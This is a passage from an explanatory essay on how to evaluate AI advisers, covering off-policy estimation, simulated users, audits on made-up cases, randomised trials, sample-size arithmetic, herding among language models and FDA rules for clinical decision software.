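The old rule must also have sometimes given each kind of user every recommendation that the new rule would give them. Suppose the app had never recommended A to careful users. The inverse-propensity formula would leave out their successes and put A's value at 15%. The self-normalised formula would give 30%, which is the success rate among the other users. The doubly robust formula would rely on its prediction for careful users, with no records to correct it.

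Hidden differences between users are the hardest problem to detect. If the app had information about which users were careful but the records omit it, the evaluator sees only that half of all users got B. Every weight for B is then 2, and the inverse-propensity estimates are the same as the raw figures, 76% for B and 35% for A. The doubly robust formula doesn't correct this, because its predictions are based on the same incomplete records.

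*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that hidden differences between cases do not bias the estimate if the system's designer sets the probability of each action and chooses at random according to those probabilities. The evaluator then knows everything that influenced the choice. Records of human advisers rarely meet this condition, because a doctor, for example, may choose a treatment after noticing something they don't record.

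### Advice written in free text

The formulas work best when a system chooses from a short list. A chatbot writes its advice and may never write the same answer twice. Language models build text from *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a new model is 5% less likely than the old one to choose each token in a 300-token answer, it is about five million times less likely to write that answer. The record then gets almost no weight, even if the new model would give the same advice in different words, while a few other answers get enormous weights. Companies that sell access to models often don't reveal the probabilities.

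An evaluator cannot replace the old answer in a past record with a new one and keep the recorded result, because the user was reacting to the old answer (*Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction*, 2026).

Several recent methods pool answers with similar meanings. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied systems that choose which prompt, or instruction, to give a language model. Their method counts a click on one film description as evidence about similar descriptions. They report a fivefold improvement in performance in a test where a language model wrote personalised film descriptions.

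*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) estimates how people would rate a new model's answers when only an older model's answers have human ratings. AI graders score both models' answers. The method then measures the graders' errors on the old answers, giving the most weight to those closest in meaning to the new ones, and uses these errors to correct the new model's score. If the graders give the new model 70% and overrate similar old answers by 10 points, the estimate is 60%.

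Xiang and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes in which people compare two models' answers. They estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to those of other models. Their average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for a doubly robust estimate and 41.4 for inverse-propensity weights, both of which used approximate probabilities because the real ones were unavailable. A larger AI grader without correction was off by 15.3 points.

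The method assumes that the graders make similar errors on answers with similar meanings. This assumption may fail for advice, since "take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" are worded almost identically. The votes also record the answer people preferred, which may not be the one that would have helped them.

Other records contain the hidden differences described above because users choose their own model. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates it highly. They prove that an evaluator can remove this bias by adding a small experiment that assigns models to users at random and a replay in which each model answers the same stored requests. The evaluator learns from the experiment how users rate different kinds of answer when they haven't chosen the model, uses this to score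 each model's replayed answers, and then averages the scores. The large set of ordinary records isn't necessary, but it can make the estimate more precise.

In Jin and Syrgkanis's tests on summaries and computer code, none of the six ways of combining the data was best in every case. Their proof also covers only single answers, not conversations, where what the user says next depends on the model's last reply and on unrecorded facts about the user. Xiang and colleagues' method has the same limit. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) tries to get around it by training a model on past records to simulate whole sequences of steps under the new system.

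Small changes to an adviser are easier to judge than large ones. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) notes that off-policy methods can be accurate when the new system is similar enough to the old one. For larger changes, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes running each new version of a conversational system on a fixed set of test cases before launch, then checking the scores against later randomised tests to learn how far to trust them.

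### Which result to count

Off-policy methods can only estimate the average of a result that somebody recorded. Chatbot records usually contain engagement, such as the number of messages, how often people return and what they click. Suppose one chatbot asks a saver about a planned house purchase, recommends a savings deposit and finishes in four messages. Another suggests a new fund every morning and keeps the saver checking prices all day. Even a perfect off-policy estimate of engagement would favour the second chatbot, even if the first gave better advice.

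Engagement also often differs from what people say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) asked Twitter users about roughly 20 tweets each and re-ranked the tweets by whether the users said they wanted to see them. The top ten tweets in the new ranking expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in Twitter's engagement-based ranking, and were less partisan and less hostile to political opponents.

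In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. These feeds overlapped less with a feed designed to maximise engagement than randomly ordered feeds did, so the participants tended to give low ranks to the items that the engagement-based feed put near the top.

Defenders of engagement data can reply that surveys are biased too. People may say they want serious news because they would like to be the kind of person who reads it, and those who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Answers can also be noisy, like those about risk tolerance, or favor flattery. A consistent wish to appear respectable could explain the news-feed result, but random error could not. Random error would make people's own feeds resemble the engagement feed about as much as expected by chance, and they resembled it less.

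Different measures can lead to different conclusions even for a single service. In the Netflix experiment, the updated system led people to finish 1.3% more titles and give 0.57% more positive ratings. But the proportion of watched titles that got a positive rating fell slightly, perhaps because people tried titles they would otherwise have skipped. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say how much their 16% is worth to viewers, since people can watch more for different reasons.

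With advice, an evaluator can often record a result that doesn't depend on users' engagement or opinions, such as how much money a saver has a year later or whether a patient's symptoms went away. Where no such result exists, the evaluator can estimate each adviser's value twice, once from engagement and once from survey answers. If different advisers score best on the two measures, at least one measure is a poor guide to what helps users.

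### Simulated users

A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the part of a person talking with an adviser. It can respond to advice that no real user has received, which past records can't cover. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulated users cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation.

Simulated users tend to be too easy to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who carried out 165 tasks with AI agents. The simulated users were excessively cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and rarely left things unclear. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated users than with people, and got more positive feedback from them.

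The errors also vary by task and by user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on shopping tasks. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an evaluator who relied on them could fail to notice that an adviser serves those groups badly.

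Advisers also have to disagree with users, and some simulated users react unrealistically to disagreement. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared what people said next in real conversations with what simulated users said at the same points. When the assistant challenged a position the user had stated, the main simulator, a GPT model, changed its behaviour much less than real people did. It often repeated its request. It also argued mainly when the assistant was wrong, and even corrected the position it was supposed to hold. A simulated saver who is meant to believe that funds never fall might correct that belief without the adviser's help. Another GPT model and two Claude models behaved more like people. Telling the main simulator to limit what it knew restored much of the missing reaction, but showing it examples of real users did not.

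Better simulations can still help to rank advisers. *SimulatorArena* used 909 conversations between people and nine models. The correlation between simulated users' and people's ratings of the models rose from 0.61 to 0.77 when the simulated users had profiles describing a person's knowledge and writing style. Such ratings are useful for choosing which versions to test on people, but they don't show how much a version would help them. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients poorly predicted how real people did.

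A simulated user that matches past conversations can still react unrealistically to a new adviser. *ConvApparel* (2026) proposes testing for this with a system that behaves differently from those in the simulated user's training records. For example, an evaluator can build the simulated user from conversations with one chatbot, have it talk to another, and compare its replies with those of real people who used the second chatbot.

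Replaying real messages avoids some of these problems. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study of people coached by AI at a board game, found that fully simulated conversations differed from human ones. The researchers instead took a real message, rewrote it in one respect and kept the rest of the conversation the same. These changes had similar effects on the coach's replies in four models. An evaluator could use this method to test whether a chatbot asks about a house purchase when a saver's message hints at one. Finding out how many savers would answer the question, change their plans and end the year better off would still require real savers.

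## Evaluation designs for advisory AI

Companies' existing records often lack information an evaluator needs, such as how likely the system was to make each recommendation or what the user had planned to do. An evaluator who can plan ahead has four better options: auditing the system with made-up users, keeping a dated record of every recommendation, running a randomised trial of access to the system, and adding small random variations to its advice.

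### An audit on made-up users

The auditor starts with a base case, such as a saver who counts in plain pounds and has to choose between the fund and the deposit for a year. Each variation changes one circumstance, and the auditor writes down the best advice before testing the chatbot:

| Change to the base case | Best advice |
|---|---|
| None | Fund |
| The saver will buy a house, with a £3,000 penalty if short of money | Deposit |
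| The deposit pays 6% instead of 3% | Deposit |
| The saver has a different name | Fund |
| The list adds an identical fund with a higher fee | The cheaper fund |

The auditor gives the chatbot each version many times, in new conversations and with different wording. Repetition separates the effect of a changed circumstance from the chatbot's ordinary randomness. It also catches rare mistakes. If a chatbot recommends the more expensive of two identical funds one time in 100, the auditor has a 90% chance of missing the mistake in ten tries, but only a 5% chance in 300.

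Running each of the five versions 300 times takes 1,500 conversations. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that using the model in the Kenyan clinic trial cost about four US cents per patient, and at that price the conversations would cost about $60. Most of the audit's expense is the time experts spend writing the cases and agreeing on the answers.

An auditor can also vary many traits at once, as Ross and Lo did. They warn that the weights their method gives each trait are unreliable if the fitted model predicts the recommendations poorly.

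An audit cannot show whether real users follow the advice or benefit from it. Real users also leave out details that made-up users state clearly, so in some versions the saver should only hint at the house purchase, and the chatbot should have to ask about it. The auditor should keep some cases private, because a developer could train a model on published ones.

### A dated record of each recommendation

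The adviser's operator can log every recommendation at the moment the user gets it. For the saver, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and version | 1 March, version 4 |
| Action | Put £20,000 in the fund |
| Conditions | The saver won't need the money for a year, and the deposit pays less than 5% |
| Alternatives | Deposit at 3%, current account at 0% |
| Horizon | 12 months |
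| Expected benefit | £400 more than the deposit on average, with a 50% chance of £4,600 less |

Someone other than the operator should store the log, so that the operator cannot delete failures or choose a more flattering horizon. An evaluator can then check whether the stated chances were right across many funds and dates, and whether users acted while the conditions still held. The evaluator can also see immediately when a recommendation is too vague to fill in the fields.

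The expected benefit is useful for checking an adviser's claims, but ranking advisers by how far they beat it would reward low promises.

Keeping the log takes little effort, apart from protecting the private details in it, but it doesn't record the baseline, which is what the user would have done without advice. The entry above compares the fund with the deposit, but the saver might have bought the fund anyway.

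### A randomised trial of access

A randomized trial can supply the baseline for judging an AI adviser. The evaluator recruits people who face a decision, measures their utility, asks about their plans, and gives a random half access to the adviser. On a date fixed in advance, the evaluator measures the results for everyone, including those who never used the adviser, and compares the two groups as assigned. The difference is the effect of offering the advice.

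When professionals make the decisions, the evaluator can randomise cases instead of professionals, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did with the judge in Dane County. This assumes that seeing the recommendation in one case doesn't change the decision in the next. They analysed only first arrests to make that assumption more plausible. A clinician who learns from a tool might use that knowledge with patients for whom the tool is switched off, so Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians. Even then, a settings error briefly gave the tool to some clinicians in the control group, and 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups.

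A trial takes far more time and money than an audit. It tests one version of the adviser on one population and may not show why the advice helped or failed. Liu and colleagues add that people may pay more attention to the advice when they know they are in a trial.

### Random variation between close options

When an advisory system rates two options as almost equally good, it can choose between them at random and record the probability of choosing each one. Because these probabilities are known, evaluators can later use the records to judge other rules that choose between the same options.

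Suppose a saver has £20,000 earning no interest. At the end of a year, a fixed one-year deposit would leave £20,600, and an instant-access account paying 2.9% would leave £20,580. The chatbot recommends each to half of such savers. If 25% follow the deposit advice and 40% follow the instant-access advice, the recommendations are worth an average of £150 and £232 per saver. Recommending the instant-access account is therefore worth £82 more per saver, although the account itself pays £20 less. About 150 savers per recommendation would be enough to detect a difference in uptake that large.

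If the adviser's estimates are right, the variation costs an average of £10 per saver here, half the gap between the options. But the method tests only options that the adviser already rates as close in value. An adviser that rates an option £500 too low will never try it. The records also cannot show whether either recommendation was better than no advice.

Liu and colleagues describe a related method, the *tie-breaking design*, which randomly assigns places among people at a programme's threshold when there are too few for all of them. An early study used it to evaluate compulsory re-employment services for people whose scores suggested they would be unemployed for a long time.

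### A protocol for the savings adviser

The four designs fit together in a single study:

1. **Audit.** Run the chatbot on the made-up savers. Don't start the trial if it recommends a dominated option more than one time in 100, or ignores a stated house purchase.
2. **Baseline.** Recruit 4,000 adults with savings to place who agree to share account data. The control group can use anything they normally would, including other chatbots, and the evaluator asks what they used.
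3. **Utility.** Before assigning anyone to a group, ask each saver what guaranteed sum they would accept instead of an even chance of £26,000 or £16,000. Someone who would accept about £20,400 has roughly logarithmic utility. Ask again in a different form two weeks later, and combine the answers. Also ask about other savings and the chance of needing the money.
4. **Access and records.** Give a random half of the savers the chatbot, and log every recommendation with the version that made it.
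5. **Variation.** When a saver's two best options are worth within £25 of each other, let the chatbot choose between them at random.
6. **Horizon.** Collect each saver's holdings every month for 12 months, so that the results include people who sell early.
7. **Primary measure.** Calculate the average certainty equivalent of the savers' holdings in each group, using each saver's own utility and odds for each type of product that an independent panel set before the trial. Subtract any penalty for running short of money.
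8. **Stopping rule.** An independent committee looks at the results after three and six months. It pauses the trial if the chatbot's users hold dominated products more often than the control group, or if they are worse off by a margin that would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000. It doesn't stop early because the chatbot is doing well.

The primary measure uses expected values because luck would hide the chatbot's effect in the actual results. Suppose the chatbot moves five savers in 100 from the deposit to the fund. If savers value every pound equally, the expected benefit is £20 per person across the whole group. But the group would actually gain £270 per person in a good year for the fund or lose £230 in a bad one. As with track records, adding more savers wouldn't reduce the effect of luck. The evaluator should still report the actual results, because the panel's odds may be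 wrong.

To see why 4,000 savers are enough, suppose that half of the control group use the deposit and half leave their money idle, and that the chatbot raises the share using the deposit to 55%, an average gain of £30 per person. A trial needs about 1,560 savers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this gain, or about 1,950 if one in five drops out.

The strict stopping threshold reduces the risk of false alarms. If a committee checked the results of a trial of a useless adviser five times and stopped whenever a difference had less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, it would stop about 14% of the time. The committee shouldn't stop the trial early for success, because an adviser that persuades people to take more risk can look excellent until the first bad month.

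### A protocol for a clinical tool

For a tool like Penda's AI Consult, the Kenyan trial is a good model with a few changes:

| | Protocol |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Usual care on the same record system with the tool switched off. Randomise clinicians separately within each clinic. |
| Utility | Ask patients beforehand how bad each outcome is, from a return visit to a death. |
| Horizon | 14 days for infections and injuries, six months for conditions such as high blood pressure. |
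| Primary measure | The share of patients whose treatment fails within 14 days. |
| Stopping rule | A safety board reviews the data after the first 1,000 patients and can change, pause or stop the trial. No early stopping for benefit. |

Randomising within clinics avoids the uneven spread that made the raw and adjusted figures conflict in the Kenyan trial. The stopping rule comes from that trial.

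The primary measure deliberately differs from the utility. Agweyu and colleagues counted a return visit with unresolved symptoms and a death as one treatment failure each, although patients would consider the death far worse. But a score that weighted deaths properly would depend on a handful of events, since the Kenyan trial recorded six deaths and 27 hospital admissions among more than 9,000 patients. A simple count of failures is more precise, so it should decide the result. The weighted score should be reported next to it to show whether the tool reduces minor failures but increases serious ones.

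Before the trial, the evaluator audits the tool on made-up patients, including emergencies. During the trial, the system logs each alert, the model version and the clinician's response. When an alert is on the border between yellow and red, the system can choose the colour at random, which would show whether red alerts change treatment or only take up time. Physicians should also examine some of the patients themselves, as in the Nigerian study.

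### How many patients the trial needs

The number of patients in each group, before allowing for clustering, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, n is 7.85 × 0.0344 / 0.000025, or about 10,800.

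Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information than an unrelated patient would. Trial designers multiply n by a *design effect* to make up for this. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 and that 10% of patients would drop out. The table applies the same allowances:

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group, before allowances | Both groups, with allowances |
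|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 7,700 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 36,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.7% | 31,700 | 106,000 |

The Kenyan trial aimed for 9,000 patients, enough to detect the first of these effects but not the others.

Running the same trial for longer would not solve the problem. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ (rho) measures how alike one clinician's patients are. With about 90 patients per clinician, a design effect of 1.5 implies that ρ is about 0.0056. However many patients a clinician sees, they provide no more information than 1/ρ, or about 180, unrelated patients would. Fifty clinicians per group can therefore supply the equivalent of at most about 8,900 unrelated patients, fewer than the 10,800 needed. The trial needs more clinicians, about 200 per group with 90 patients each. The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients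 in 12 weeks, and a trial with four times as many clinicians could do the same.

A trial needs far fewer patients when it measures a more common outcome. About 600 per group, before allowances, would be enough to detect the fall in treatment errors that the earlier Penda study found. Expert ratings are a poor guide to whether patients get better, but the smaller sample makes them tempting as a primary measure.

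### Is it fair to withhold or vary advice?

A trial can justify withholding an advisory tool from half of its participants when nobody knows whether the advice helps, because the control group may lose nothing. Even with 9,691 patients, the Kenyan trial could not establish that the tool prevented treatment failures. Withholding the tool is harder to defend when good evidence of benefit already exists, or when a missed warning could be fatal. Agweyu and colleagues excluded patients who needed emergency care and asked both patients and clinicians for consent.

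Evaluators can instead let everyone use the adviser and invite a random half of them to try it. But if the invitation raises use by 30 percentage points instead of 100, the trial needs about 11 times as many people.

An adviser that chooses at random between options it rates as equal may be wrong that they are equally good. If it always picked the same option, though, it could give every user the worse advice without anyone finding out. The operator should tell users that the adviser sometimes chooses at random, and should not randomize decisions that users cannot reverse.

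### When the model changes before the trial ends

Agweyu and colleagues tested a May 2025 release of GPT-4o and published their results in 2026, after much stronger models had come out. They describe the findings as a "temporal benchmark" instead of a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. The results of a 12-month savings trial could also be out of date by the time they are published.

The evaluator can keep the AI system on one version for the length of the trial, but the results may then apply to a product that no longer exists. Alternatively, the evaluator can test the service as it updates. The results then describe what users received, but can't be attributed to a particular version.

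An audit can help an evaluator apply an old trial's result to a new version of the system. Suppose the new version gives the same recommendation as the old one in 90% of the audit's cases, and a changed recommendation can make at most £600 of difference to a saver. If the cases are typical of real users, and users respond to the same advice in the same way, the average benefit changed by at most £60 per person. If the old version's measured benefit was £200, the new version's average benefit is at least £140. If it was £30, the new version could leave savers worse off on average, so the evaluator needs a new trial or a test on the changed cases.

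### When stated preferences are wrong

The trial scores advice against what savers say about risk, but their answers vary from one occasion to the next. This matters most if the evaluator and the chatbot rely on the same answer. If a cautious saver ticks "high risk" by mistake and the chatbot recommends the fund, an evaluator who uses the same answer will give the advice full marks. The protocol therefore has the evaluator ask savers about risk separately from the chatbot, on two different days, without sharing the answers with the chatbot.

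The evaluator can also report how much of the chatbot's measured benefit depends on the savers' answers. Moving idle money into the deposit is an improvement at any level of risk aversion, so if most of the benefit comes from that, errors in the answers hardly matter.

### When everyone gets the same advice

Advice that is right for a few people can be wrong when many follow it, and a small trial can miss this. A trial of 4,000 savers is too small to move the price of a large fund's assets, but advice from a popular chatbot might. If 100,000 savers each put £20,000 in one fund on its advice, they invest £2 billion. Suppose this raises the price of the fund's assets by 2% before most of them buy, without changing what the assets are later worth. The £20,000 then grows to £20,588 on average instead of £21,000, leaving savers with £12 less than the deposit would have paid.

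Using different chatbots may not spread the risk much. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study of more than 300 language models, which found their errors were strongly correlated, most of all among the larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies. The paper also cites evidence that trading in companies that are hard to analyse became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. This may be because many investors were relying on the same models, though there could be other causes.

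Models can also copy the opinions they read. *Fin-Bias* (2026) tested whether models' investment ratings matched those of human analysts. When the report they read included the analyst's rating, many models scored above 90% on the paper's measure of herding. But commercial models such as GPT-5 still averaged from the mid-80s to the low 90s when the rating was removed, so much of the agreement comes from reading the same facts in the same way. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models that could see one another's current recommendations moved about four to nine times as far from their independent judgement as people did in an earlier experiment with music downloads, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed. Reasoning models moved much less than others.

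However, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. These results ease the concern about copying, but a chatbot that ignores everyone else's opinion can still give a million users the same answer. The survey also notes that none of the studies it reviewed had applied standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents.

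The operator can use the dated record to add up how much money its advice sends to each investment in a day and compare that with normal trading. When the effects are local, an evaluator can randomise whole towns. For example, a symptom checker might be available to 10% of people in some towns and 60% in others. If hospital waiting times rise in the second group of towns, the advice is also making people without the symptom checker wait longer. National markets have no unaffected group to compare, so researchers have to rely on simulations. TwinMarket, a simulation described in the survey, ran up to 1,000 AI investors, and optimism spread among them until it produced bubbles.

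Crowding doesn't affect all advice. Giving up smoking is as good for the millionth person as for the first.

### What researchers and regulators ask for

Several researchers have proposed judging advisers by their effect on decisions. Liu and colleagues recommend testing systems on past data or in a restricted setting before launch, then running field trials. In *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang propose scoring an adviser by how much it improves on what the expert would achieve alone, minus the burden of using it. Advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts the expert's own judgement, and settling the disagreement takes time. If a clinician spends two minutes on each red alert and one alert in 50 prevents a treatment failure, each prevented failure takes 100 minutes of the clinician's time. The system should withhold advice when the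 expected gain is smaller than the burden. A less accurate model can also be the better adviser if it does well on the cases the expert handles poorly. Wolczynski and colleagues tested these ideas on real data with simulated experts.

In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the AI added little time. A full evaluation should still measure consultation time.

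Regulators ask for less. The US FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains which software the agency doesn't regulate as a medical device. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, give recommendations to health professionals, and let them review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Software that advises patients directly counts as a device. So does software for urgent decisions, because the professional has no time to check it.

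The FDA's guidance recommends telling professionals how the developer built and tested the software, what the clinical studies found, and what patient information is missing. The FDA does not enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. The FDA also warns of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

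A tool that meets the conditions can reach clinicians without its maker showing the FDA that it improves their decisions. The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians can judge the advice for themselves, but the studies in Kenya and Nigeria give reason to doubt this. An evaluator can test the assumption by including some wrong recommendations in made-up cases and counting how many the clinicians reject.

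FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, comes closer to the four designs. It is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. According to a consultancy's summary, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), developers would first test the finished product on standard cases, with repeated runs and reworded questions, much like the audit. Sending too many or too few people to hospital would count as a failure.

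Developers would then confirm the results by testing the tool on past patients' data, running it without showing anyone its output, testing it with actors playing patients, having clinicians judge its answers in real cases, or conducting a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial. Only a study with a comparison group can measure what clinicians or patients would have done without the tool. The paper says not every product would need a prospective study, and it does not specify how large the studies should be.

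The paper also raises the question of whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it. A pilot scheme already does this in part, since it lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from the usual authorisation before launch, according to MedTech Dive. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing views.

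Monitoring can detect when a tool's answers get worse, but it cannot show that the tool helps without a comparison group. If treatment failures rise from 2.0% to 2.3% after launch, the cause could be the tool or a bad flu season. A company that launches in stages could choose by lottery which clinics get the tool first. The failure rate at the clinics still waiting would then show the effect of the flu season without the tool.
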